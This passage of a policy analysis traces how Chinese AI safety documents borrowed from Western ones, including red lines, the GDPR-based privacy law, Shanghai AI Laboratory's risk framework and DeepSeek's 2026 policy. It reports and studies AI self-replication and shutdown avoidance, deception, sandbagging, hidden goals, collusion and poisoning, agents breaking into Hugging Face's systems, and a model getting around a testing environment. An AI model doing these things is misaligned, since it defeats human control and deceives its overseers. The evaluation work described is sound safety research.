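| September 2024 | TC260's framework, first edition | AI might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
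| December 2024 | The pledge | Research on "uncontrollable elements" |
| September 2025 | TC260's framework, second edition | A principle of "preventing loss of control" |
| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | "Loss of control" (失控) of AI |

The Oxford statement was the first joint statement to contain the idea, and CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces its wording. By then, Chinese documents had included the general aim of human control for two years. Concordia AI recorded that Li called it a red line two months before the Beijing dialogue, so the scientists did not introduce that term to the Chinese leadership either.

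What they could have introduced is the detail. Two of the five red lines from Beijing, on self-copying and the pursuit of power, also appear in the scenario that TC260 published six months later. This is the closest match in the sequence, and it is where the trail breaks. TC260 wrote in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) that it was implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative, and no known document or participant connects the scenario with the dialogue. TC260 had mentioned self-copying in February, before the scientists met in Beijing, and the White House had included it in the American companies' promises in 2023. Self-awareness is not among the Beijing red lines at all. (The Venice statement can't have been a source, because that meeting ended the day before TC260 published.)

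The idea also became weaker at each step. In Beijing, the scientists wanted to prohibit systems that could copy themselves without approval. TC260 wrote only that such systems could not be ruled out, and the companies promised research in their pledge. CAICT removed that wording in July 2025. That same month, Wei and Hu signed the Shanghai statement, which calls for "Global Verifiable Red Lines". Hu chairs a governance group on the AIIA's safety committee. They may not have worked on their institute's revised pledge, but it contains no red line.

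The dialogues are more strongly linked to the second edition of TC260's framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the July 2025 dialogue. China Daily reported that one of its researchers, Wang Yingchun, wrote in a commentary for the internet regulator's website that the new edition was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival. The regulator evidently trusted someone from an institution close to the dialogues to interpret the principle, but that doesn't show that he or his laboratory wrote it.

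Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026 contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote for DigiChina. She doubted that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She found no clear sign that China's leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

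### How much contact proves

Meetings let people pass on ideas, but the listeners may already agree with them. Chinese officials have used language much like the scientists'. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes one official who wanted mankind to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". A government that talks this way has good reason to promote scientists who want human control and international cooperation. Officials would have welcomed the Beijing statement whether it had changed their minds or matched what they already believed.

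Beijing also had diplomatic reasons to take up the subject. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* includes an American account of talks under President Biden. According to that account, China was unreceptive to the topic at first, but became more willing to discuss it after realising that the world was looking to the two most powerful countries for leadership and that talking had little downside.

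Some observers doubt that the experts matter much. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judges that many academic debates have had limited influence on policy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a major state-affiliated think tank's report, which acknowledges the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranks it a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely soon.

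However, at least one scientist with such worries did reach the leadership. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and that July he warned publicly that AI which improves itself could escape control, Concordia AI reported. Outsiders see only summaries of Politburo sessions, so they can't tell whether he gave the same warning there. He is not among the signatories of the first four dialogues, which suggests that the idea could also reach the leadership through domestic channels.

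The AI safety institute is a well-documented example of an idea that passed from the West to China. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. At a Beijing conference the following June, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised the subject. When CnAISDA appeared in 2025, its backers introduced it as "China's version of an AI Safety Institute". There is no comparable record for the December 2024 commitments. The contacts make it very likely that leaders of some signatory companies knew about red lines by spring 2024, but they are only weak evidence about who supplied the pledge's wording.

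### Chinese contributions to international texts

Ideas also travelled out of China. The Beijing red lines, which Chinese and foreign scientists wrote together, became a reference point abroad. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, signed in Venice, proposed that developers should have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross these lines.

That title also seems to have come from China, since Xue had led the drafting of a paper on the same theme by several Chinese institutions two months earlier. But the Oxford statement, signed by scientists from both countries, had already called AI safety a global public good in 2023, and it is not known who first suggested the phrase.

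Zeng had signed the Beijing statement, but *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, which he wrote with Guan and colleagues, called the statement's five red lines "somewhat ad hoc" and proposed deriving red lines from a theory of existential risk. They rate an event by the share of humanity it affects, how badly it harms those people and how long recovery takes. This approach builds on work by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, so it is hard to call either Chinese or Western.

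In his Seoul speech, Tse made a more specific request, that the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Bengio led, cover the misuse of chemistry as well as biology. Concordia's notes to the speech cited work on such risks by researchers in China and elsewhere. Tse's colleague Kwan Yee Ng was one of the report's writers, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, so his request could go directly to people able to act on it. Three Chinese scientists also helped oversee the report.

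Hu and a colleague from CAICT are among the contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, along with staff of Alibaba Cloud, China Telecom and the University of Cambridge. The text proposes a framework centred on the United Nations, the forum that China has traditionally preferred.

### The exchange in late 2026

Politics has made these contacts harder to maintain. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of AI, which had co-hosted the Beijing dialogue, on its list of organisations subject to export restrictions. The listing gives American institutions a reason to be careful about working with the academy, though it doesn't stop scientists from meeting.

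The Chinese and US governments held their first AI dialogue in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They had no more direct engagement on AI safety until President Trump visited China in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a new dialogue, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was less hopeful. In September, China's state security minister warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger the country's critical infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

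The scientists have continued to meet. In London in April 2026, Yao, Bengio and others signed a fifth statement, warning that people with little technical skill could have some state-level hacking abilities within a year. The signatories concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse and treated loss of control as one of the longer-term challenges, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Bengio and Xue took part in Concordia's forum in Shanghai that summer.

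Open models now provide another channel, which doesn't require people to meet. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with a model from Zhipu, now called Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. China introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open models.

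## The Personal Information Protection Law as a precedent for selective borrowing

The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 shows much more clearly than the December 2024 commitments what Chinese drafters take from a Western text and what they leave out. The law closely resembles the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in many places, and China's legislature published drafts and an account of how it wrote the law. CAICT has published neither for the commitments.

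### Eighteen years of drafting

China began work on a privacy law long before the GDPR existed. In 2003 a State Council office asked the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences to prepare one. According to DigiChina's *China’s Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance*, a team under the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua studied the rules of the EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada, and finished a draft in 2005. In an interview, DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), Zhou said the draft stalled because a government reorganisation took away the project's momentum and misuse of data was not yet a pressing problem.

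Zhou mentions Xu Yuyu, a student from a poor family who died after fraudsters used her personal information to steal her tuition money. Legislators meanwhile added separate privacy rules to criminal, consumer and cybersecurity law, and formal drafting of a single law began in 2018. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as the principal drafters. That office is the same organisation as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which would later supervise the law.

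The drafters were fairly open about using foreign models. When Liu Junchen of the Legislative Affairs Commission presented the first draft in October 2020, he told legislators that the draft combined China's national conditions with international experience (立足国情与借鉴国际经验相结合). According to the National People's Congress gazette (2021), he named the OECD, APEC and the EU, and said the drafters had followed other countries in extending the law beyond China's borders. In August 2021, some legislators and experts proposed borrowing a right to data portability from foreign legislation, and the reviewing committee added one.

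Singer argues that foreign ideas need a Chinese label to last in Chinese policy. When introducing the bill, Liu gave it a Chinese label and cited its foreign sources in the same sentence, so Chinese drafters don't have to hide their borrowing, at least from legislators. But the law itself cites only the Constitution. CAICT's 2026 blue book uses Liu's verb, 立足 ("grounded in"), for domestic industry practice, but its preface omits any matching reference to foreign sources. The pledge had no introduction like Liu's, so we can infer little from the fact that it doesn't mention foreign sources.

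### Five points of comparison

The table compares the GDPR text published by EUR-Lex with Creemers and Webster's (2021) English translation of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*.

| Point | GDPR | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal grounds for using data | Six, including consent, contract, legal duty and legitimate interests (Article 6) | Seven, including consent, contract, legal duty, health emergencies and news reporting (Article 13) |
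| Individual rights | Access, correction, erasure and portability, among others (Articles 15 to 20) | The same four, with portability on conditions that the CAC sets (Articles 45 to 47) |
| Reach beyond the border | Offering goods or services to people in the EU, or monitoring their behaviour there (Article 3) | Providing products or services to people in China, analysing or assessing their activities, or other cases set by law or regulation (Article 3) |
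| Impact assessments | For processing likely to create a high risk (Article 35) | In five cases, including sensitive data, automated decisions and exports (Article 55) |
| Maximum fine for a company | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Article 83) | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover (Article 66) |

The rule on the law's territorial reach is the clearest case of borrowing. *From Brussels effect to gravity assists* (Li and Chen, 2024) traces the two European tests to a 2012 European Commission proposal and finds nothing similar in Chinese legislation until the first draft of the privacy law in 2020. Liu also acknowledged a foreign model. No clause in the December 2024 commitments has all three kinds of evidence: wording with no domestic history, an earlier foreign version, and an acknowledged foreign model.

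The law's individual rights are also close to the GDPR's, but Chinese legislators adapted them. They let relatives consult, correct or delete a dead person's data, which the GDPR does not cover. The idea came from China's Civil Code, which already let relatives defend a dead person's name and reputation. Legislators also banned companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices, after complaints about the practice in China.

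The GDPR and China's Personal Information Protection Law both require impact assessments for some data processing. Under Article 36 of the GDPR, a company must consult its data protection authority before it starts processing if the assessment shows a high risk that it has not reduced. The Chinese law lists what an assessment must cover and makes companies keep the report for three years, but it does not require this consultation.

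The Chinese law's maximum fine is a higher percentage of turnover than the GDPR's, though the law does not specify that this means worldwide turnover. The top rate applies only in grave cases. Regulators can also fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan each and temporarily bar them from senior posts.

### What China left out and what it added

The most noticeable omission from Article 13 is the EU's "legitimate interests" ground, which lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs to do so for a legitimate purpose and the person's own interests do not outweigh that purpose. An online shop might rely on this to search its customers' orders for signs of fraud. In China the shop would need consent or another ground on the list, such as a contract or legal duty that made the search necessary. The list ends with "other circumstances provided in laws and administrative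 regulations", so the State Council can add grounds without amending the law.

The Chinese law also does not create an independent supervisor. The GDPR defines a supervisory authority as "an independent public authority", and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees that independence. Article 60 of the Chinese law puts the CAC in charge of coordination and gives supervisory duties to other ministries and local governments as well. Legislators did see the use of independent oversight, because Article 58 requires the largest platforms, but not the state, to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders.

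Most of the additions concern data leaving the country:

- **Localisation:** Operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle more personal data than a limit set by the CAC, must store it in China (Article 40).
- **Security assessment:** The same companies must pass an assessment organised by the CAC before they send such data abroad, unless the rules exempt them.
- **Countermeasures:** The CAC can restrict or ban the supply of data to foreign organisations that harm Chinese citizens' data rights or national security (Article 42). China can also retaliate against countries that discriminate against it over data protection (Article 43).

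Smaller exporters can instead use certification or a standard contract, both of which have European equivalents. But they also need each person's separate consent, whereas in the EU consent alone can sometimes justify a transfer.

The law's data localisation requirement was a deliberate choice. It extended a rule from the Cybersecurity Law, and the drafters kept it even though the US-China Business Council (2021), writing for more than 240 member companies, had asked them to remove it because it was inconsistent with the GDPR.

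### Who gets to decide

Li and Chen call this selective borrowing and compare it to a gravity assist, in which a spacecraft uses a planet's pull to gain speed on its way somewhere else. They argue that the GDPR gave Chinese legislators tested provisions and some legitimacy for a law that serves state control over data. On this reading, China took the technical tools of European privacy law but not the limits on state power that were a large part of their purpose. The University of Cologne's data protection blog similarly describes protection against data collection by the Chinese government as "embryonic".

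The legal texts only partly support this. Articles 33 to 35 apply the law to state bodies, which may not go beyond what their legal duties require and must normally tell people that they are using their data. Li and Chen themselves find that these articles, as written, differ little from the European rules. The GDPR also has gaps, since it does not cover police investigations and lets each member state decide whether to fine public bodies. In August 2021, Chinese legislators added a reference to the Constitution after members cited its protection of human rights and personal dignity.

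The law limits what the state can do, but China left out any outside body that could enforce those limits. If an agency breaks the law, Article 68 makes its superiors or the departments that supervise data protection responsible for ordering a correction. Li and Chen add that lawsuits against public bodies are rare.

The Personal Information Protection Law's omission of legitimate interests as a legal ground for processing personal data does not fit the theory. The GDPR lets companies rely on this ground but bars public authorities from using it when they carry out their tasks, so leaving it out made China's law stricter for business without changing anything for the state.

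More of the changes fit a different description, in which Chinese legislators adopted the duties and rights but kept the important decisions for the authorities. A European company initially weighs its own interests against its customers', while a Chinese company has to find its purpose on an official list. The CAC, not an independent supervisor, oversees the system, sets the conditions for portability and decides which large exports of data may go ahead. Companies have some freedom over how to comply, but the state still determines what they may do. Zhou points out that the draft let companies choose the timing and focus of their audits and did not prescribe how to assess risks.

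### Whether the December 2024 commitments fit

The commitments look like another case of selective borrowing. They share several practices with the Western texts but leave out the thresholds, although CAICT had described them in its report that month.

But thresholds limit companies, not the state, so CAICT could have kept them if Chinese drafters mainly removed limits on state power. The privacy law also does not suggest that Beijing avoids burdening companies, since legislators set a higher percentage fine than the EU and did not let companies rely on legitimate interests to process personal data. The precedent therefore gives little support to the idea that CAICT dropped thresholds simply because they were strict. Concern about growth could still explain the decision, since a privacy fine costs a company money but a threshold might stop it from building its best model.

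The omission makes more sense if the authorities wanted to decide which risks are intolerable, much as they kept the important decisions for themselves in the privacy law. But the Seoul text invites governments to contribute to the thresholds, so signing it need not have excluded Beijing. CAICT's pledge also lets companies define their own "safety risk baselines", which is odd if only the state should set limits.

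Impact assessments are the closest parallel. Both Chinese texts call for companies to examine a risk, but unlike the GDPR and the Seoul commitments, neither specifies what companies must do if the result is bad.

### How far the comparison holds

A law needs definitions, procedures and penalties that regulators and courts can apply, and a tested foreign model can save its drafters years of work. CAICT had much less to gain from a foreign model, because its staff could have written most of the six short promises from their own earlier reports. The privacy law makes it more plausible that a Chinese institution consulting a Western text would keep some parts and drop others, but it can't establish that CAICT consulted the Seoul commitments.

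The GDPR also affected access to the EU market, whereas the Seoul commitments opened no market to anyone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes the EU's influence on foreign rules as the "Brussels Effect", in which companies that must follow EU rules to sell in Europe may press for similar rules at home, and governments may copy them to make trade in data easier. This difference would seriously weaken the precedent if market pressure had produced the Chinese law, but Li and Chen doubt that it did. China had no realistic prospect of the EU recognising its data protection as adequate, given the scale of state surveillance, and it sold few digital services to Europe. If Li and Chen are right, Chinese drafters borrowed from the GDPR mostly because it was useful, and they could have used the Seoul text in the same way.

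Scholars also disagree about how European the law is. IPS Journal's *A Chinese law made in Europe* describes it as made in Europe. Lawyers at Han Kun wrote in 2020 that the draft drew on the GDPR and other foreign laws for its definitions, reach, penalties and legal grounds, while also building on China's Civil Code and Cybersecurity Law. Zhou accepts that some provisions resemble the GDPR but thinks it reasonable for countries with the same problems to arrive at similar rules. He adds that some experts trace the European model to principles first developed in the United States.

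Li and Chen found that Zhou's 2005 draft already mirrored the EU's 1995 directive in its principles, individual rights and legal grounds. Some of what looks like the GDPR in the 2021 law may therefore have reached China more than a decade before the GDPR did. The origins of the December 2024 commitments are similarly hard to trace, because most of what they share with the Seoul text was already in the White House's list.

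Li and Chen also expected the resemblance to be temporary, with China's concern for control over its own data gradually moving the law away from the European model. The evidence is mixed. In March 2024, shortly before their article appeared, the CAC relaxed some of its rules on sending data abroad. Li and Chen attribute this to China's diplomacy and its need for economic recovery, not to a move towards the European model. Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data* describes a later draft rule that would make large platforms keep personal data in state-approved data centres. If China's AI commitments followed the course Li and Chen expected for the privacy law, later Chinese documents on frontier risk should have less in common with Western ones than the pledge did.

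## Where Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework got its parts

Seven months after the December 2024 commitments, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the much more detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is closer to the Western texts than the commitments are. Under the framework, a developer should suspend a model's development, its release or both if the model crosses a red line, and the companies' commitments contain no similar provision.

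The laboratory, a state-backed research institute, also tested models against the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported results for 18 models in July 2025. Version 1.5 of the report (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published under the same title in February 2026, covered tests of 13 newer models.

### From scenario to zone

The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divides the work into identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, with continued monitoring afterwards. Risks fall into four domains, each with its own source of threat:

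- **Misuse:** outsiders who want to cause harm
- **Loss of control:** a model's own tendency to undermine human control
- **Accidents:** mistakes by operators or by the model, especially in critical infrastructure
- **Systemic risks:** a mismatch between AI and the institutions around it

Developers then break each risk into three parts, which the laboratory calls E-T-C analysis. The deployment environment is where the model runs and what it can reach. The threat source is who or what would cause the harm, and the enabling capability is what the model would need to be able to do.

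To assess a risk, developers need two kinds of line. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. Yellow lines mark concrete scenarios that could lead to that outcome, so they work as early warnings. The test results put a model in one of three zones, and the zone determines the response:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
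| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control the release |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

Take self-replication, in which a model sets up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. Suppose a company runs an AI agent on rented servers. The environment is dangerous if the agent can reach the internet and has the passwords to the company's cloud account. The threat source is the model's own tendency to undermine control, for example by trying to avoid shutdown. To succeed, the model would need to find its own weights, copy them and the supporting software to a new machine, and get the copy running.

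The red line here might be an agent making copies of itself that spread across machines and that the company can't find or switch off. For illustration, the yellow line could be the agent copying itself once in a sealed test. An agent that fails to copy itself is in the green zone. If it succeeds, it is in the yellow zone, and the company might take away its cloud passwords, restrict its network access and release it to a few customers first. If it can also keep its copies running while operators try to delete them, the testers would have good reason to put it in the red zone.

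The three-part analysis helps the company choose a safeguard. Removing the passwords changes the environment, while further training might weaken the model's tendency to resist shutdown. Either could prevent the scenario, even though the model would still be capable of copying files.

The zones reflect a broader idea, the "AI-45° Law", which Yang and colleagues at the laboratory proposed in 2024. Despite its name, it is a principle that safety should keep up with capability. On a graph of safety against capability, equal progress in both follows a 45-degree line. A model whose capability rises from 40 to 60 while its safety rises only from 40 to 45 has fallen below the line. However, capability and safety have no common unit, so the angle depends on how researchers scale the axes.

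Version 2.0 of the framework still has red lines, since DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy refers to their categories. The project's website listed version 1.5 as the current release in April 2026, so version 2.0 probably came out later that year. In July, Concordia AI launched the second version of its own monitoring platform, which then covered more than 80 models from 16 companies, according to Xinhua. It tracks five risks: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

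### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues tested 18 models, and none crossed a red line. Eight of the models were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. The others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Risk area | What the testers looked for | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Solving hacking puzzles, and turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
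| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge, refusals and the ability to correct faulty lab procedures | Most models might be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, and deliberately doing badly in tests | Most models green, several reasoning models yellow |
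| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developer's aims while pursuing others | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on another machine | Most models green, several reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone |

(Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer.)

The biological and chemical result is the least certain. Chen and colleagues could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and wrote that a firmer conclusion would need detailed study of how an attacker might use the models. They did not assign collusion a zone because it is a systemic risk, and a single model's capabilities are not enough to judge it.

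Safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion gradually fell in newer models. By the standard of the AI-45° Law, developers were going in the wrong direction in these three areas.

Only five of the 18 models were proprietary, so if most of the 18 were in the yellow zone for persuasion, at least five of those were open. The framework prescribes controlled deployment for yellow-zone models, but a developer loses most of its control over a model once anyone can download the weights.

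For the February 2026 report, Liu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and the biological and chemical tests. The models they tested included eight from six Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. All but Moonshot had signed the December 2024 commitments, directly or through an affiliate. The second round did not include DeepSeek, which had been in the first.

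Liu and colleagues made PACEbench, the laboratory's set of simulated cyberattacks, harder by adding 17 complex scenarios, for a total of 32 environments. The models could quickly solve easy and moderately difficult hacking puzzles, but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex analysis of compiled software. They often succeeded on the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own errors.

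Other new tests covered agents that change as they work. An agent may save a dangerous shortcut in its memory, or write an unsafe tool and reuse it. Liu and colleagues call this "misevolution". They also watched OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that interacting there might not make the agents less safe. They added a self-replication scenario in which the model faced repeated threats of termination.

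The report gives more space to safeguards, and the results were mixed:

- **Persuasion:** A new training method reduced the shift in models' opinions by up to 62%, without loss of general ability.
- **Cyberattacks:** Having one AI attack a system while another repaired it, over repeated rounds, improved the rate at which flaws got fixed.
- **Deception:** Between 1% and 5% of bad training examples was enough to make models dishonest about unrelated subjects. Reducing the share of such examples helped only slightly.
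- **Misevolution:** Safety reminders in the agents' instructions gave only superficial protection.

Chen and colleagues gave a zone to every test in their summary table except the one on collusion. Liu and colleagues' table has no zones, and their introduction describes what the models did without placing them above or below a line. Their report is therefore more useful to an engineer who wants to fix a model than to an official who wants to know whether a company should release it.

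These results are also getting old. Liu and colleagues included only models available by 31 January 2026, and in August Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its own platform had risen severalfold.

### Foreign sources that the laboratory credits

Both reports begin with a discussion of frontier risk that cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR. The laboratory's researchers had therefore read the main Western work and, unlike CAICT in the pledge, acknowledged it. They cite it for the idea of frontier risk, not for any particular threshold.

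Liu and colleagues credit Google for their distinction between "uplift", in which AI helps a human attacker, and "autonomy", in which AI carries out the attack. They test uplift with puzzles from CyBench, an American benchmark, and autonomy with their own PACEbench.

Some of the software used in the 2025 tests was British. Chen and colleagues ran the general tests of coding, mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and following instructions on OpenCompass, a Chinese open-source platform. For tasks that require a model to use tools over many steps, they used Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On GAIA, one such test, scores ranged from 4.9% for Meta's smallest model to 61.2% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

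Inspect, a British government tool, runs tests and records the results, but it doesn't determine which results are dangerous. Its use is good evidence that Chinese researchers trust the tool, but it isn't evidence that they got their red lines from Britain.

Some of the vocabulary also clearly comes from abroad. Chen and colleagues define uncontrolled AI research in terms of a model that secretly pursues an inner "mesa-objective". Evan Hubinger and colleagues coined that word in 2019 for a goal that a model acquires in training, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Two groups would not invent such an odd word independently, so its use is evidence of borrowing. The companies' pledge contains no similarly distinctive detail.

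### Where the red lines came from

Chen and colleagues credit the red and yellow lines to the framework itself. Tracing the lines to any earlier source means comparing the framework's wording with older documents and looking at who wrote it.

| | OpenAI's framework of 2025 | Seoul commitments | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit measures | Capability | Severe risk that remains after safeguards | An unacceptable outcome and the scenarios leading to it |
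| Lower level | "High": strong safeguards before release | None | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Upper level | "Critical": halt development until safeguards are specified | Do not develop or deploy the model | Red: suspend development, deployment or both |

The two levels resemble OpenAI's, since the lower one leads to safeguards and the upper one to a halt, but the wording is closer to the Seoul text. Companies in Seoul agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. Chen and colleagues define red lines as "intolerable thresholds" and would suspend a model in the red zone "until risks are adequately mitigated". The word "intolerable" very likely came from Seoul, or from someone who knew the Seoul text well, because it appears with the same qualification and the same two remedies. The word alone would prove little,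 since it is common in risk management.

Concordia AI was in a position to know it, because its founder, Brian Tse, spoke at the Seoul summit. He called there for red lines, early-warning tests and set responses, and described red lines as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community". The Shanghai framework has all three, with yellow lines as the early warnings. No similar link is known between the Seoul summit and the drafting of the industry pledge.

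But some of Tse's red lines came from the Beijing dialogue, which Chinese scientists had helped lead. The framework's threshold logic is Western in form, but some of its ideas about what counts as crossing a red line may therefore be partly Chinese.

The definition of loss of control also has mixed origins. On the project's website, it covers AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The January 2025 edition of the international safety report led by Yoshua Bengio uses the same phrase and also distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. Borrowing is the only plausible explanation. But the report was an international project, and one of its writers, Kwan Yee Ng, worked for Concordia AI, so the framework's drafters were partly reusing a colleague's work.

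Older risk management is another likely source. The project's website mentions scales for severity and likelihood, which companies have long used for hazards such as fires and fraud. The sequence of identifying, assessing and treating a risk is also in ISO 31000. These methods work best when there are past accidents to count. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), frontier frameworks also have to prepare for risks that have not yet emerged. Yellow lines are one way to do this, because a developer can test for a warning sign without knowing how often the disaster would happen.

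Five months before the Shanghai framework came out, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) published one with nearly the same title, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They work mostly at SaferAI, a French organisation, and they aimed to bring the rigour of other high-risk industries to AI companies' safety policies. The Shanghai drafters may well have seen it, but the similar title is weak evidence that they did. "Frontier AI" and "risk management framework" were both standard terms by then, and two groups could easily have combined them independently.

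### What the laboratory added

The AI-45° Law is the laboratory's own, and the project's website takes its name from it. The idea that safety should keep pace with capability is not unique to China, but it fits official language well. TC260, for instance, gives equal weight to development and safety (发展和安全并重) in the principles of its 2026 framework. The laboratory depends on the state, so it had good reason to describe safety as supporting progress rather than slowing it. This roughly fits Singer's idea that foreign concepts need a Chinese label to last, although here the label doesn't hide the foreign sources, which the researchers cite a few lines away.

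The combination of three elements in E-T-C analysis also seems to be original, though security specialists have long considered who might attack, how and through what opening. Unlike OpenAI's thresholds, the analysis includes the environment from the start. A model that is safe in a closed test may be dangerous with access to a power company's controls.

Two of TC260's later grading criteria, setting and level of intelligence, roughly correspond to environment and capability in the Shanghai framework. TC260 could have learned from that framework, but regulators also have an obvious reason to be stricter about AI in a power station than in a game.

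The laboratory's choice of risks sometimes differs from Western practice. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework of 2023 and removed it in 2025, a few months before Chen and colleagues made it one of their seven risk areas. They also kept a Western-sounding category name, uncontrolled AI research, but gave it a different meaning. On AI that improves AI, OpenAI is mainly concerned with how much a model could speed up research. The laboratory tested whether a model would secretly pursue its own aims, and in 2026 added tests of whether agents pick up bad habits.

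Shanghai AI Laboratory may also have influenced safety work abroad. On his Tsinghua University page, co-author Zhou Bowen says that international AI safety institutions have adopted the report by Chen and colleagues. He doesn't name them, so it is hard to tell whether they used its methods or only cited it.

### Why the industry pledge still had no red lines

Chen and colleagues first posted their report on 22 July 2025 and revised it on 26 July. That day, a representative of the laboratory joined CAICT's president in Shanghai to present the July 2025 commitments framework, according to the technology site IT之家. The laboratory thus put its name to two AI safety documents in the same week, but only the report had red lines and a rule for stopping.

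This counts against some explanations of the missing thresholds. CAICT and its partners could not have overlooked the idea, since one of them had just published it. The subject cannot have been off limits either, because a state-backed institute would hardly have announced red lines during China's main AI conference if it had been. The laboratory also didn't wait for official criteria, since TC260 introduced its grading principles only that September.

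The best remaining explanation is that a company that signs a rule for stopping may have to shelve its best product, while researchers can propose the same rule without giving up anything, particularly when no model they test has crossed the line. This supports Singer's view that worries about growth kept red lines out of the pledge, though CAICT may simply have kept the old text because seventeen companies had already agreed to it.

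The framework is also a different kind of document from a Western company's. When OpenAI publishes thresholds, it describes what it will do with its own models. The laboratory develops models too, under the name Intern, but both evaluations cover only other developers' models. The laboratory had no authority to suspend any of these, so Alibaba, for example, could have released a model even if the laboratory had put it in the red zone.

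The framework therefore shows that a prominent Chinese institution had adopted most of the Western approach by 2025, cited several of its Western sources and added some ideas of its own, but not that Chinese companies had accepted that approach. A company that wanted red lines could now get them from people it already knew in Shanghai. By November 2026 DeepSeek was paying Concordia AI, one of the framework's two publishers, to test its model for the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026).

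## DeepSeek's 2026 risk policy and its mixed sources

On 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia AI published its test, DeepSeek released a twelve-page summary of its policy on systemic risk (AI系统性风险管理政策摘要). DeepSeek had signed the December 2024 commitments, which contain no red lines and no rule for withholding a model. The new policy has both, but they mostly govern whether to let the public download a model's weights.

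### What DeepSeek promises

DeepSeek tests its models for four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), the testers ask what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The last answer depends on how people access the model. Filters on DeepSeek's servers can block dangerous requests made through its website or programming interface (API), but anyone who downloads the weights runs the model without those filters. DeepSeek therefore approves online use and weight release separately, and it tests the model in all four areas with the filters off before releasing the weights.

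How much approval a model needs depends on how it compares with other models. DeepSeek uses two reference groups: the strongest models that anyone can download, and the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three tiers:

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
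|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards that preferably still work after release, thought about releasing in phases, and approval by an ethics committee |
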